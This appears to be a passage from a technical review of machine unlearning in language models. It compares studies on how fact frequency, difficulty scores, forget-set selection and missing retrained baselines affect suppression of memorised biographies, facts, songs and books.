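A fact can be typical because many documents state it, even if no two use the same words. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether such facts are harder to unlearn. They trained models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest, in biographies with varied wording.

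After training, the models answered about 80% of new questions correctly for both frequent and rare people, so one could not tell from their final accuracy how often they had seen each fact. The researchers then unlearned the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete biographies instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy after unlearning answers about frequent people than after unlearning answers about rare ones. Larger models kept more of their ability to complete biographies. Training the model to answer "I don't know" left accuracy on biographies above 98% for both groups.

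Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They compared frequent facts about capitals, books and other subjects with rare ones, which appeared at most a hundredth as often. For the same loss of general performance, the frequent facts were harder to suppress. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent answer, its performance at judging whether the answer was true never fell below 99%.

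These results measure suppression, not the removal of training examples. In the biography experiment, the models had never trained on the question-and-answer pairs in the forget set, so a model retrained without those pairs would be equivalent to the original. Retraining without one biography of a frequent person would leave about nine others and change little. A model retrained without any of a person's biographies would have to guess the employer, whether the person was frequent or rare. Frequent facts can therefore be hard to suppress yet need little unlearning when the request covers only one document.

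### Estimating difficulty before unlearning

The difficulty score that Cheng and colleagues use to build easy and hard forget sets is based on circuits. An example's circuit is the set of internal connections that contribute most to the model's answer. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the circuit's similarities to those of the easy and hard examples from the two-level search, the score is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

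A score near 0 predicts that an example is easy, and a score near 1 predicts that it is hard. The model relied more on connections in its earlier layers for easy examples, and more on longer paths through later layers for hard ones.

On TOFU, a dataset of invented author profiles, all four methods in the main results had lower unlearning efficacy on the hard sets. The difference ranged from 10.2 points for a combination of ascent and descent to 18.3 points for NPO. Performance on retained profiles was also 2.4 points lower on average. Efficacy here measures how little the model's answers overlap with the original ones, so it rises whenever the answers change, even if they change more than they would with retraining. Cheng and colleagues also give a single starting efficacy, 22.0, instead of one for each set. If the model recited the hard set more accurately to begin with, part of the 14.1-point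 average difference in efficacy existed before unlearning. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also defines difficulty for individual texts.

A method called EGUP instead uses similarity to the retain set to decide how strongly to unlearn each text. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, start from the weight

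$$w_i = e^{-\cos(e_i,\, \bar{e}_R)},$$

where $e_i$ is the model's internal representation of forgotten text $i$ and $\bar{e}_R$ is the average representation of the retain set. They then rescale the weights within each batch. A text that resembles the retained data gets less pressure, because a retrained model would probably still predict it well. Their example is "X is born in Y" when the retain set contains "The birthplace of X is Y". The paper's abstract describes the weighting the other way round, but the algorithm matches the formula.

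The reasoning applies to typical text, but the average representation is a crude way to find such cases. One paraphrase among thousands of retained sentences barely changes the average, so the formula could fail to detect the example that motivated it.

EGUP also needs a stopping point, so it uses another language model to guess how a model that had never seen the text would answer. For one invented author of French literature, a model that had not seen the text answered "Alternate History", and the guess was "Science Fiction". When Liu, Lou and colleagues unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors with NPO and gradient descent on the retain set, adding EGUP raised forget quality (the p-value described earlier, where 1 is the best score) from 0.09 to 0.79 for Phi-1.5 and from 0.00008 to 0.96 for Llama-2-7B. The improvement depends heavily on the base method, since forget quality stayed below 0.0001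 when EGUP was added to three others.

### Choosing which passages to forget

All the experiments above start with a known list of texts, but a person who wants a language model to stop revealing something usually can't see its training data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, simulated the mistakes this can cause. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors. In one request, the forget set contained only five of the ten. In another, it also contained five facts the model had never learned.

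| After 60 steps of gradient ascent | Original model | Five learned facts | Five learned and five unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of requested facts the model had learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Probability of learned facts missing from the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Probability of facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the shorter request, the model's performance on the missing facts declined about as much as on facts about other authors, so forgetting barely spread from one fact about a person to another. Adding facts the model didn't know to the request hardly improved forgetting but did much more damage. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of the unknown facts overlapped strongly with those of the retained data. Unknown facts also start with a high loss, and gradient ascent pushes hardest on high-loss examples. Retraining without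 the unknown facts would change nothing, so it would have been right to leave them out.

Their remedy is to prompt the model with questions about the person and build the forget set from the answers it produces consistently. This somewhat resembles a lowest-loss rule restricted to one person, and it has a similar weakness. A consistent answer doesn't show which document the model learned it from, or even that it is true.

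Songs and books are harder still, because pieces of them appear in many places. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call the choice of passages "forget set curation" and test it with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs and 50 books. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one training corpus, at least 147 documents contained text that matched the song. A work can also contain text older than itself. About 20% of the song "Red Terror" matched a corpus compiled before the song's release, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

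For each request, CleanSlate takes 50 works that the model can partly reproduce. It gives the model 100 characters from a work and tests whether the model assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters. If those 100 characters are 25 tokens, a passage that passes the test has an average loss of at most 0.28 per token, so every request includes works with some low-loss passages. The benchmark then counts how many such passages become harder to extract, both in the requested works and in all other works.

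The researchers compared forget sets found by searching training corpora with sets taken directly from the requested works. The second kind is unrealistic because it uses the test passages themselves. The table gives averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities. UNDIAL trains the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set.

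| Source of the forget set | Method | Fall in extractable passages, requested works (%) | Fall in extractable passages, other works (%) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Requested works | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Requested works | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
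| Requested works | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

With SimNPO, suppression ranged from almost none to complete, depending on the choice of passages. With UNDIAL, passages found by keyword search worked nearly as well as the requested works. No combination of method and passages strongly suppressed the requested works without also suppressing others. Retraining without 50 works should leave most other songs and books about as easy to extract as before, so a fall of more than 80% in their extraction is severe damage, even without a retrained model for comparison.

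Jha and colleagues did not match the sizes of the forget sets, and larger sets also led to more training steps. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) does control for size, and the choice of examples still affects the results. It compares 236 examples of the target facts with 236 examples chosen to include supporting facts, from which a model could work out the target. On a model with 27 billion parameters, including the supporting facts raised the unlearning score by 0.033 to 0.167 across five methods. It also lowered the score for preserving nearby knowledge with every method, in one case from 0.857 to 0.745.

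### The missing retrained model

Retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier takes less than an hour, but hardly anyone retrains a large language model to test unlearning. Experiments on TOFU avoid most of the computation by fine-tuning an existing model on author profiles. The "retrained" model is the same existing model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. This works because the authors are invented. With a real author, the model would retain whatever it had learned about them before fine-tuning.

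The OLMo and CleanSlate experiments include no retrained model. They can show that a fact or lyric remains in the model's outputs, but not whether it would remain after retraining without the forget set. Their measures of difficulty are therefore not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, who compared image classifiers with retrained ones. A finding that common facts are hard to suppress doesn't contradict a finding that weakly memorised images are easy to unlearn.

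A researcher could make the missing comparison with small language models by separately unlearning the sequences that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted and a random set of the same size, then comparing each result with a model retrained without that set. The researcher would first have to decide whether to delete partial matches too, because the retrained model completes about 40% of the deleted sequences if partial matches stay in its training data and about 1% if they are removed.
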